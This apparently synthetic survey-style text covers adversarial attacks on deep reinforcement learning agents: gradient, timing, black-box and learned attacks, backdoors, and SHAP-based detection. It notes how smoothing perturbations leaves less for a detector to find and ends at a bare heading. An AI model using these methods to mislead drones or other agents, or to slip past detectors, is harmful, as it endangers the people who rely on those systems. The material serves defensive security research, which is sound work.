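# Adversarial manipulation of deep reinforcement learning agents and its detection through input importance

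## Deep reinforcement learning agents and the importance of their inputs

Deep reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It has produced programs that play Atari games, Go and StarCraft, and engineers are applying it to robots, drones and self-driving cars. These programs often work directly from raw sensor data, such as camera images, which makes them vulnerable to adversarial manipulation. An attacker who can alter the data slightly can make the program act wrongly, even when a person would not notice the change. One proposed defence is an alarm that tracks how much each input contributed to each decision and goes off when the contributions look abnormal. Whether such an alarm can work depends partly on how "contributed" is defined.

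### How an agent learns to act

The program that acts is the agent, and everything it acts upon is its environment. The two interact in time steps. At each step, in the standard formulation that Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, adopt, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number in return, the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions; here it is a neural network, or a simple procedure wrapped around one. Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the total of all future rewards, in which every further step of delay shrinks a reward by a factor γ (gamma), usually a little below one:

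return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

For example, Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated quadcopter to fly around obstacles to a goal about 20 metres away. Its observation consists of recent depth images, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour, plus the bearing and distance to the goal. Its action is two numbers, forward speed and rate of turn. The network outputs both as values between −1.5 and 1.5, and separate code multiplies the second by 30 to get degrees per second. The reward is 5 points for reaching the goal, −2 for crashing and a bonus for passing a checkpoint. At every other step, it depends on how much closer the drone has come to the goal.

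*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, distinguishes the observation from the state of the world because a real agent can rarely access the complete state. For example, the state of a drone's surroundings includes the wind and the wall behind it, but the observation may be only a depth image of what lies ahead. This difference matters for security because an attacker can falsify the observation without changing the state. The drone could then hit an obstacle that the falsified image doesn't show.

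Rewards often come late. In an Atari game, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the effect of a move on the score may show only after thousands of time steps. A value function deals with the delay by estimating the return in advance. The action value Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation,

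Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γQ(s′, a′) ],

where s′ and a′ are the next situation and the next action. The equation supplies a target for training. Where the network's estimate on the left differs from the right-hand side, the algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the estimate closer.

Mnih and colleagues built the deep Q-network, or DQN, on this principle. Their network takes the last four frames of a game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and has one output for each joystick action (4 to 18, depending on the game). Each output estimates its action's value, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. DQN learned only from the pixels, the score and the end of each game, yet it beat earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. A network trained for one game could not play another well, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement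 learning and games.

Picking the action with the highest output works for a joystick, which has a short list of discrete actions. A steering angle can take any value in a range, and finding the best one would require a new search at every time step. Dividing the range into a few settings does not help much. Lillicrap and colleagues calculate that an arm with seven joints and three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions.

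Their algorithm for such continuous control, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), uses two networks. The actor is the policy, which takes an observation and directly outputs an action. The critic takes an observation and an action and estimates the action value. During training, the critic learns from the rewards through the Bellman equation, and its derivative with respect to the action shows how to change the action slightly to increase its estimated value. The chain rule converts this derivative into an update to the actor's weights. With the same settings throughout, DDPG solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks, including car driving. After training, only the actor is needed to choose actions. Hickling and colleagues used DDPG for their drone.

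Two later algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), appear throughout the literature on attacks. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced SAC, which also has an actor and a critic. Its actor samples each action from a distribution, and training rewards it both for a high return and for keeping that distribution broad. PPO improves the policy directly and limits how far each update may move it. In *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) attribute PPO's stable training to that limit and count PPO among the most widely adopted methods in practice. PPO can also handle discrete actions.

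The effect of an attack depends on whether the agent's actions are discrete or continuous. A DQN agent chooses the action with the highest output, so a disturbance either changes that choice or has no effect on the action at that step. A continuous actor's output can shift by any amount. A disturbance might push a drone slightly or far off course, so evaluators have to decide how large a deviation counts as a successful attack.

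### What an attacker may know and touch

How dangerous an attack looks depends heavily on what one assumes about the attacker. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. For a reinforcement learning agent, the weights of the policy network matter most, because anyone who has them can calculate how the action responds to each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge and can at most watch the system or send it queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

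Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but justify studying them as a way to test systems against the worst possible adversary. Their definition of white-box attacks also includes adaptive attackers, who know which defences are running and plan around them. These attackers matter most for a detection method, because one that catches only attackers unaware of it is of little use.

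A black-box attacker can still attack the agent through a surrogate policy. According to *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most existing work trains such a surrogate, computes the attack on it and relies on the attack transferring to the real agent. Training the surrogate from scratch requires access to the original training environment, which an outsider may well lack. The attack is also weaker against the real agent than against the surrogate. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons: the changes fit the surrogate's decision patterns rather than the real agent's, and they tend to overfit, exploiting quirks that only the surrogate has.

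Attacks also differ in their timing and target. During training, an attacker may tamper with the experience from which the agent learns, so that it learns a policy the attacker has chosen. In operation, the agent's weights normally no longer change, so the attacker has to mislead a policy that is already trained. Wu and colleagues list five possible targets: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. Falsified rewards do harm only while the agent is learning from them. Observations can be attacked both during training and in operation, and these attacks are among the most studied.

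In one respect, agents are harder to attack than image classifiers, which give a single answer. An agent keeps acting on new observations and may recover from a mistake. Wu and colleagues note that the damage may therefore take several steps to show. For the same reason, a detector does not need to catch the first altered observation, provided it catches one soon enough.

### How to score a detector

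A detector is a separate program that decides at each time step whether the agent is under attack. Its detection rate is the share of attacked steps it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of normal steps it flags. Many detectors output a score between 0 and 1 and flag a step when the score is above some threshold, which Hickling and colleagues set at 0.5. Lowering the threshold generally raises both rates, so neither means much without the other. For example, a program that flags every step has a detection rate of 100 percent, but its false-alarm rate is also 100 percent.

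Papers often report accuracy instead, the share of all steps that the detector judges correctly. If p is the share of steps under attack, then

accuracy = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × (1 − false-alarm rate).

As the formula shows, accuracy is a weak measure because it depends on p, which the experimenter chooses. Hickling and colleagues tested their detectors on 1,000 normal and 1,000 attacked states, so p was one half. A detector with 90 percent accuracy on such a test makes 200 mistakes. If all of them are missed attacks, it detects 80 percent of attacks and raises no false alarms. If all of them are false alarms, it catches every attack but also flags one normal step in five. The accuracy is the same in both cases, but the difference would matter to a pilot. If only one step in a hundred were under attack, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99 percent accurate.

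Hickling and colleagues' results table has a column confusingly headed "Detection Rate", although the figures in it are accuracies by their own definition. They also caution against comparing their results with those of work that judges a whole episode at once, since a detector with many chances to detect an attack will score higher than one that must decide immediately.

### Gradients and masks

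Input importance is a number for each input that expresses how much it contributed to one decision. Drawn over an image, the numbers form a saliency map. A toy drone with four inputs is enough to compare the definitions. It computes a turn score,

score = w·x, with w = (2, −1, 0.5, −1.5),

and turns right if the score is positive. For the observation x = (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) the score is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.15. The drone turns right, but narrowly, and a small hostile change to the inputs could reverse the turn.

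The measure of importance that takes the least compute is the gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each input, which tells us how fast the output would change if the input moved a little. For a neural network, one backward pass, the same operation used in training, computes all these derivatives. For the toy drone, the gradient is w for every observation. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a further change in an input, which is what an attacker wants to know, but not how much the input's present value has contributed. For example, the drone's fourth input has a steeper slope than the second (1.5 against 1, ignoring signs), yet it lowers the score by only 0.15, while the second lowers it by 0.4.

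Masking measures that more directly. This method hides an input, by setting it to zero or blurring that patch of the image, then runs the network again and records how much the output changes. Cheng and colleagues report that Greydanus and colleagues made saliency maps this way in 2018 for agents that play Atari games, by disturbing parts of the frame and observing how the policy changed. Masking is slow because every masked patch needs its own run of the network. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) used both gradient and masking methods to check its findings about which objects game-playing agents rely on. Agreement between methods is useful because saliency maps have no ground truth to test them against, and researchers dispute how far to trust them.

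On the toy drone, setting each input to zero in turn lowers the score by 0.6, −0.4, 0.1 and −0.15, which are exactly the four terms of the sum. They match only because the inputs do not interact. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give an example in which inputs do interact. A patient with only fever or only cough has a sickness score of 5, a patient with both has a score of 2, and a patient with neither has a score of 0. For the patient with both, hiding either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5. Masking therefore assigns −3 to each symptom, although together they raise the score from 0 to 2.

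### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. It fixes the problem in the sickness example by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the score. Fever adds 5 when it comes first and subtracts 3 when it comes after cough, so its average is 1. Cough also gets 1, and the two add up to the score of 2. When Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit in simple cases like this one, their answers matched Shapley values much more closely than they matched the other methods tested.

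For any number of inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here F is the set of all inputs, S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The second bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. The first bracket is a weight. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain it as the probability that exactly the inputs in S arrive before i when the inputs arrive in random order.

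Lundberg and Lee gave the name SHAP to importance values that they built on this formula, and they proved a uniqueness result. Consider all methods that explain an output as a constant plus one contribution per input. Only the Shapley values meet three conditions at once: the contributions and the constant add up to the actual output, an absent input gets zero, and an input never loses credit when the model changes so that it contributes more. The first condition is the one to remember. Written out, it reads

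φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(baseline).

A network cannot run with an input missing, so a baseline value has to replace it. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices: zero, the average over the data, a sample from the training data, or a blurred copy of the image. Lundberg and Lee define the constant as the model's average output when none of the inputs is known, and in practice that average comes from a set of reference observations. In either case, the SHAP value of input i is its share of the difference between the current output and the baseline output. With another baseline, that share can change even though the network and its decision stay the same.

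The toy drone example shows how much the baseline affects the result. For a linear score with independent inputs, the formula simplifies to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), where bᵢ is the baseline value of input i. The table gives the results for a baseline of zero and for one in which every input is 0.2.

| Input | Value x | Gradient w | SHAP value, baseline 0 | SHAP value, baseline 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
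| 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Sum | | | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both baselines happen to give a score of zero, so both columns add up to 0.15. But the fourth input favours a left turn in one column and a right turn in the other. Both results are correct because the input has a negative weight, and its reading of 0.1 is higher than zero, which favours left, but lower than the typical reading of 0.2, which favours right. A detector that learns normal importance values using one baseline must therefore keep using that baseline.

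### How DeepSHAP approximates the values

The exact formula takes too much computation for a real agent. Four inputs make 16 groups and 20 make more than a million, which is roughly where Sarpong and Commey place the limit of exact calculation. The depth images of the Hickling drone hold 163,840 values. A random selection of groups or orders can be used instead of all of them, but this still takes too many runs of the network for a drone that must decide several times a second. Lundberg and Lee, for example, used 50,000 samples to explain the classification of small images of handwritten digits.

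DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in the same paper, builds on an earlier method named DeepLIFT and treats a neural network as a chain of simple parts. The algorithm runs the network on the observation and on the baseline, then measures how much each part's input and output differ between the two runs. The output difference divided by the input difference is the part's multiplier. Working backwards from the action, the algorithm multiplies these multipliers along each path through the network and adds up the paths, much as the chain rule does with derivatives. Multiplying the result for an input by that input's difference from its baseline value gives the approximate SHAP value.

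A single artificial neuron illustrates both the method and its error. The neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a common design known as a ReLU. Both inputs are 1, and both baselines are 0.

- In the baseline run the sum is −2 and the output 0. In the actual run the sum is 1 and the output 1. The output has moved by 1 while the sum has moved by 3, so the multiplier is 1/3.
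- The first input accounts for 2 of the 3 units by which the sum moved and gets 2/3. The second accounts for 1 and gets 1/3.
- The exact Shapley values are 1/2 each, because neither input on its own lifts the sum above zero. Whichever arrives second brings the whole output.

The total is right in both cases, and only its division among the inputs differs. DeepSHAP is exact for a linear model like the toy drone, where every multiplier is a fixed weight. In a deep network, it treats each non-linear part as a straight line between the baseline and the observation. It also assumes that the inputs are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not, but it is faster than sampling.

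Hickling and colleagues applied DeepSHAP to their drone, using a sample of 30 states to set it up. They concentrated on the rate of turn because the forward speed stayed near its maximum throughout. A positive SHAP value favours a right turn and a negative one a left turn. SHAP values are additive, so the researchers summed those of the depth image into a single number and plotted it beside the values for the bearing and the distance. Over a flight through the test course, the bearing's value always favoured turning back towards the goal, while the depth image's value responded to obstacles. Where an obstacle had forced the drone off its line, the two values favoured opposite turns until the way was clear. The distance to the goal hardly affected the rate of turn.

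The sum of all the importance values followed the drone's turning command, except for a small gap that stayed constant throughout the flight. Hickling and colleagues interpret this gap as the network's natural tendency to turn slightly left. Under the sum rule, the gap is the baseline output, which is the network's average turn over the reference states. A different sample of reference states would generally change both the gap and the importance values for the same flight.

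## Attacks that alter what the agent observes

An observation attack changes the data the policy receives but not the environment itself. Attackers usually limit the size of the change so that neither a person nor a simple check detects it. In most studies this limit, the perturbation size ε (epsilon), is the largest amount by which any single input may change. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes two goals an attacker may have. Some attackers look for the smallest change that alters the network's output. Others, including most who attack agents, fix ε and look for the most damaging change within that limit.

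### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues devised for image classifiers, finds such a change approximately in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

The loss is a number that rises as the network does worse. For each input, the sign of the loss gradient shows whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the loss. The attack uses only this sign, not the gradient's size, so it moves every input up or down by the full ε.

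The toy drone from the previous section turns right because its score, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1.5x₄, is 0.15 for the observation (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1). An attacker who wants a left turn has to push the score below zero, so each input moves against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.04 the observation becomes (0.26, 0.44, 0.16, 0.14), and the score is

0.52 − 0.44 + 0.08 − 0.21 = −0.05.

The drone turns left, although no input has moved by more than 0.04. Anything above 0.03 would have been enough.

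The attack shifts a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which for the toy drone is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2. The sum has one term per input, so large inputs favour the attacker. An Atari agent that takes in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs. If each had a weight of only 0.01 or −0.01, the absolute weights would add up to about 282, and an ε of 0.001 would shift the score by 0.28, more than the toy drone's shift with an ε forty times as large. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and their typical effect is √28,224 = 168 times smaller. Networks with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, which partly offsets the attacker's advantage.

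FGSM treats a deep network as if it were linear, although it is not. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) explains that this works because deep networks often learn functions made up of large linear pieces. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) found that random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did little harm to an agent playing Pong, whereas FGSM succeeded at far lower levels (they tried 0.001 and 0.005).

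### A loss without a right answer

An attacker can raise an image classifier's error on an image's correct label, but frames of Pong aren't labelled with correct actions. Huang and colleagues therefore assumed that the trained policy plays well and treated its preferred action as the correct one. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the policy gives to that action, so the loss grows as the action becomes less likely.

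Attacking a DQN agent takes an extra step because a tiny change to the pixels almost never changes which action has the highest value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. For the attack calculation only, Huang and colleagues used the softmax function to convert the action values into probabilities, with higher values getting higher probabilities.

When actions are continuous, the attacker can instead look for the altered observation that moves the agent's action farthest from its normal one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced this maximal action difference attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, and *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it as a benchmark. The 2026 paper also tests attacks that steer agents towards whatever their critics predict to be most dangerous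 or most rewarding. Steering an agent towards reward can be harmful because it may cross its safety limits in pursuit of that reward.

A third option is to lower the critic's estimate of the situation. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a lower estimate does not guarantee a worse action. They report that attacks through the critic needed an ε of 0.2 or more on two simulated walking robots, compared with 0.01 for their Atari agents.

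Huang and colleagues were the first to test FGSM on trained agents. They used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms: DQN, the actor-critic method A3C, and TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. For each combination they attacked up to three of the best policies and averaged the score over ten runs. In many cases an ε of 0.001, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, cut the score by half or more. Every combination of game and algorithm was vulnerable, and DQN agents were the most vulnerable.

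A perturbation with an ε of 0.001 disappears when a computer stores the image in the usual 8-bit format, whose brightness levels are about 0.004 apart. This makes the result striking but limits the threat, because the attacker would have to change the numbers inside the agent's software after the camera image is converted to network input.

The researchers also tried a variant that limits the total change instead of the change per pixel. With the same ε, the limit is about 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 inputs from black to white. This variant did the most damage. In one Pong frame, the most effective change within the limit was to draw a fake ball below the real one.

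### Many small steps

FGSM computes the gradient once and then moves as far as ε allows. If the gradient changes along the way, the step can miss the best perturbation. Suppose that raising one input by u changes a score to |u − 0.02|, and the attacker wants to minimize the score. At u = 0 the score is 0.02 and the slope is negative, so the attacker increases u. A single step of 0.04 overshoots the minimum and returns the score to 0.02. Two steps of 0.01 bring the score to zero.

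The basic iterative method (BIM) therefore repeats FGSM with a small step size η and recalculates the gradient each time. After each step, it cuts back any input that has moved more than ε from its original value:

δ ← clip( δ + η · sign(gradient of the loss at x + δ), −ε, ε ),

where δ is the change so far. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the same scheme but usually starts from a random point within the limit. The random start matters for the action-distance loss. At the unaltered observation the distance is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient there gives no direction. Some versions also replace the sign with a rescaled gradient, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, do.

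On the toy drone, four steps of 0.01 give the same result as one step of 0.04 because the gradient is the same everywhere. On a deep network, the extra steps usually produce a stronger attack, but each requires another pass through the network.

### When to strike

An agent's wrong action changes everything it observes afterwards, whereas a classifier's answer to one image does not affect the next. A drone that has drifted towards a wall has to act from a worse position even if the attacker stops, and further errors add to the first. But many errors do no harm; in Pong, for example, it hardly matters how the paddle moves while the ball is flying away from it. An attacker who picks the right moments can therefore do a lot of damage with few interventions, which also gives a detector fewer chances to catch the attack.

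Kos and Song tested this on a Pong agent trained with A3C, using FGSM with an ε of 0.001. When they altered every tenth frame, about 125 per episode, the attack was not particularly effective. It was much more effective when they altered only the frames in which the agent's value function was above a threshold, meaning that the agent was close to winning a point, even though this changed about 120 frames per episode.

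In the same experiment, they also calculated a change on every tenth frame and reused it on the next nine, rather than leaving those nine untouched. This worked as well as calculating a new change for every frame and required less computation.

Lin and colleagues proposed a different timing rule in 2017. According to *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2020), the attacker converts the action values into probabilities, subtracts the smallest from the largest, and attacks when the difference exceeds a threshold. A large difference, such as 0.9 for the best action and 0.02 for the worst, means that the choice of action matters, whereas misleading the agent when all the probabilities are similar would do little harm. Lin and colleagues also designed an "enchanting" attack, which lures the agent step by step into a state the attacker has chosen.

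In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) measured how much an attack's effect depends on the frames used to compute it. Their DQN agent drove a car in the simulator TORCS and scored 571.4 points in 500 frames without an attack. They then computed a single change, with an ε of 0.05, from some of the first 60 frames and added it to every later frame. The score fell to 30.3 when they used the 20% of those 60 frames in which the action values varied most, and to 302.5 when they used the 20% in which the values varied least.

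### The attacker's own decision problem

Timing rules are shortcuts, because the best attacker would judge each false observation by its effect on the rest of the episode. This is the same kind of problem that the agent has to solve. Zhang and colleagues gave it its standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, the discount factor γ, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the current state and action. The adversarial version adds a set B(s) of the observations that the attacker may present when the true state is s, for example all observations within ε of the true one.

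At each step the attacker picks a false observation ŝ from B(s). The agent acts on ŝ, but the reward and the next state s′ follow from the true state s. For a policy π that no longer changes, the return under the worst possible attack obeys a Bellman equation with a minimum in it:

V(s) = minimum over ŝ in B(s) of the expected value of [ r + γV(s′) ], with the action drawn from π(ŝ).

Zhang and colleagues proved that applying the right-hand side again and again converges to the exact worst case.

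The researchers illustrate the difference from ordinary reinforcement learning with three states. The best normal policy takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in states 2 and 3. If an attacker presents state 1 as state 2, and both other states as state 1, the agent takes the wrong action every time and earns nothing. A policy that acts at random still earns something, because it ignores its observation and the attack has no effect on it. The researchers extended this example to prove that there may be no optimal policy, because protecting the return from one state can mean giving up some from another.

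Another of their theorems shows how errors can accumulate. The largest possible loss of return is at most α times the largest shift in action probabilities that the attacker can cause at a single step, where

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest possible reward.

The factor in front of the reward is 182 with γ = 0.9 and 19,802 with γ = 0.99. This bound is far too loose to predict real losses, but it shows that small errors can add up more when an agent plans further ahead.

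These results assume an agent that acts only on its current observation. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that an agent with memory can in principle do better by spotting patterns in the sequence of false observations.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a practical way to build the long-term attacker described in the 2020 paper, which did not include one. If the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment. The attacker's action is then the false observation, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Any deep reinforcement learning algorithm can train a network to choose these false observations.

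In tests on two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, an earlier strong attack made the robots stop, and they earned less than a tenth of their normal reward. The learned attacker made them move backwards, which earned them a large negative reward. The learned attacker doesn't need the agent's gradients or weights, but it must first run the agent many times in its environment.

The same work shows that agents can be vulnerable even without a neural network. In a small grid world, the researchers calculated the best policy exactly, without using a network. An attacker who could shift the agent's observed position by one square still made it walk into traps repeatedly. The policy relied on knowing exactly where the agent was, so a better network would not have helped.

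When the observation is an image, a learned attacker would have to output a number for every pixel, which is hard to learn. PA-AD, an attack from 2022, avoids this. As *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) explains, its learned component chooses the direction in which to push the agent's action, and a separate numerical calculation finds the pixel changes that push it there.

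### Perturbations computed in advance

An attack on an agent as it acts must be computed before the next observation arrives. Tekgul and colleagues measured about 16 milliseconds per frame in Pong, and FGSM took roughly 1.8 milliseconds, which is fast enough. The greater obstacle is that an Atari agent acts on its last four frames, and by the time the attacker can compute a change to all four, three are already stored in the agent's memory.

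One attack uses a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that misleads the agent whatever the observation. The attacker records one episode, keeps the frames in which the choice of action matters most, and searches for a pattern that changes the agent's action in 95 percent of them. For a DQN agent playing Pong, this preparation took between half a minute and two and a half minutes. During the game, the attacker only adds the pattern to each new frame, which takes 0.027 milliseconds.

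Tekgul and colleagues tested DQN, PPO and A2C (a relative of A3C) on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, with ten episodes per result. The stronger of their two patterns cut the score by more than half in every experiment once ε reached 0.004. At 0.01, all the attacks they compared, including FGSM, completely degraded the agents' performance, except for the PPO agent on Freeway. FGSM remained the strongest attack for a given ε, but it requires access that a real attacker may not have. The patterns' success fits what Kos and Song found when they reused a change over ten frames. Successive observations are similar, so a change that works on one often works on the next.

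An attacker can also design a fixed pattern using input importance, the same information a defender would monitor. In *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked a program trained with reinforcement learning to spot malicious network traffic. They used importance values to choose which traffic features to change, and report better results than earlier universal attacks.

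### Attacks without the weights

Huang and colleagues also attacked agents whose weights they treated as unknown, using a substitute policy trained either with the same algorithm from a different random start or with a different algorithm. The attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less, but for most games even a substitute trained with a different algorithm lowered the score significantly. Wu and colleagues cite later work in which attacks designed against A2C also reduced the returns of agents trained in other ways, though the attacker had to strike more often. These attacks may work across agents because different agents share weaknesses. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), Korkmaz found in 2023 that some directions of change mislead agents regardless of their policy, including agents trained to be robust.

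An attacker who can query the agent can estimate the gradient for each pixel without a substitute policy, by raising the pixel slightly, then lowering it, and comparing the two outputs. Pan and colleagues compared the approaches on their driving agent, whose normal score was 571.4. With an ε of 0.05, FGSM with the real weights reduced the score to 5.8, FGSM through a substitute policy to 45.2, and estimated gradients to 11.9.

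The drawback is that an image of 84 by 84 pixels takes 14,112 queries, far too many to make between two frames. The researchers cut this to about 3,500 by testing pixels at random and then exploring around the influential ones, and the attack still reduced the score to 43.2. They also tried estimating the gradient on only the first ten frames and reusing the resulting change for the rest of the drive, which left the agent with 9.4 points. Random noise applied in the same way did no harm.

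A one-step attack can do more damage when it is computed through a substitute model than when it uses the agent's real weights. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, with an ε of 0.005, FGSM through a substitute reduced the score from 8,257 to 2,150, while FGSM with the real weights reduced it only to 3,448. White-box FGSM therefore does not show how far an attack can lower the score.

Inkawhich and colleagues assumed an attacker with even less access, who can alter the agent's input and eavesdrop on its signals but cannot use the training environment or query the agent. Their example was a vehicle that sends its camera images to a server over a wireless link. From the intercepted data they trained three kinds of substitute model, which predicted the agent's next action, its future reward, or the next frame. Attacks computed on the action predictor did about as much damage as attacks computed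 on a full substitute agent in all four Atari games tested. Attacks computed on the frame predictor were generally weaker, but they matched the others in Breakout, where the agent's actions almost entirely determine the next frame.

Inkawhich and colleagues also found that small random noise alone hurt ordinary agents badly, which is hard to reconcile with the findings of Kos and Song. They therefore first trained all their agents to tolerate noise. Without this precaution, some of the damage that researchers attribute to an attack might be damage that any disturbance would cause. They also found that an iterative attack transferred no better than a one-step attack, probably because the extra steps overfit the stand-in.

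Robots do not seem much harder to attack in this way. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who has only recordings of the task done safely, which need not come from the robot under attack. The attacker uses these recordings to build a substitute policy and a model of the safety limits. The attacker needs no weights, gradients or extra queries, but must be able to change the controller's input at every step. *SEBA* (2025) extends black-box attacks to agents that choose continuous actions from images. It claims to be the first study of any attack on such agents, but Hickling and colleagues had attacked their depth-image drone three years earlier.

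### The strongest attacks of 2025 and 2026

The newest attacks coordinate their changes to the observations over time. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* trains a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on sequences of observations, actions and earlier changes. The transformer then produces each new change in one pass, as part of a series. Wang and colleagues attacked DreamerV3, an agent that acts on an internal summary of everything it has observed. An isolated disturbance fades from this summary as new frames arrive, so a strong attack has to keep pushing in a consistent direction.

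Wang and colleagues found such directions by first running PGD against the agent's critic on 600 frames and extracting the 32 patterns that best accounted for the resulting changes. During the attack, they adjusted only the mixture of these patterns and smoothed it from one frame to the next. The table shows the average scores from both papers. The Breakout agent used PPO, and the walker is a simulated two-legged robot.

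| Attack | Breakout, weights known | Breakout, substitute only | DreamerV3, walker | DreamerV3, Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 426.6 | 426.6 | 952.3 | 21 |
| FGSM | 40.6 | 130.3 | – | – |
| Maximal action difference | – | – | 934.7 | 7 |
| Fixed pattern of Tekgul and colleagues | – | – | 730.9 | 18 |
| PA-AD | 65.7 | 99.9 | 786.8 | 17 |
| *Advantage-based Temporal Attack* | 6.9 | 20.2 | – | – |
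| Wang and colleagues | – | – | 704.0 | 3 |

The Breakout agent lost more than 95 percent of its score even when the attacker had no access to its weights. This result makes the new method look somewhat better than it does overall, since its overall advantage over earlier learned attacks is only about 3 percent. The limit in that work applies to the overall size of the change, not to each pixel, so its results are not directly comparable with results reported elsewhere at a given ε.

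DreamerV3 held up much better. Wang and colleagues used an ε of 24/255, or about 0.09, more than ninety times the value Huang and colleagues used to halve the scores of simpler agents. The walker still kept about three quarters of its reward, and the Pong agent outscored its opponent. Each figure comes from only five episodes, but memory appears to weaken attacks that work frame by frame. Plain PGD on all pixels reduced the walker's reward by only 12.6 percent.

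The attacks rank differently from one column to the next. The fixed pattern was the second strongest against the walker but barely affected the Pong agent, while the reverse was true of the maximal action difference attack. PA-AD, which plans ahead, did worse than one-step FGSM on Breakout when both had access to the agent's weights. PA-AD also changed the walker's actions more than any other attack, but reduced its reward less than the attack of Wang and colleagues did. An agent or detector that withstands one of these attacks may therefore fail against another.

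Agents with an internal model can also be attacked through that model. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes a white-box attack that moves the agent's internal summary towards that of an entirely different state, so the agent plans from a situation it is not in. A second attack disrupts how the model represents the effect of actions on the agent's movement.

The smoothing that Wang and colleagues used may be the most troublesome development for detecting attacks. Their attack reduced the walker's reward by 26.8 percent without smoothing and by 26.1 percent with it, but smoothing cut the change from frame to frame by almost two thirds, which leaves much less flicker for a detector to find.

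## Attacks through opponents and hidden triggers

An observation attack requires access to the agent's data. Most people who share a road or a market with an agent lack this access, but their actions still affect what it observes. In an adversarial policy attack, the attacker exploits this influence by training another agent to act in ways that make the victim agent fail. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the policy before deployment, usually during training, so that a particular trigger later causes harmful behaviour. Both attacks can work even when the victim's sensor readings are accurate.

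### Winning by falling over

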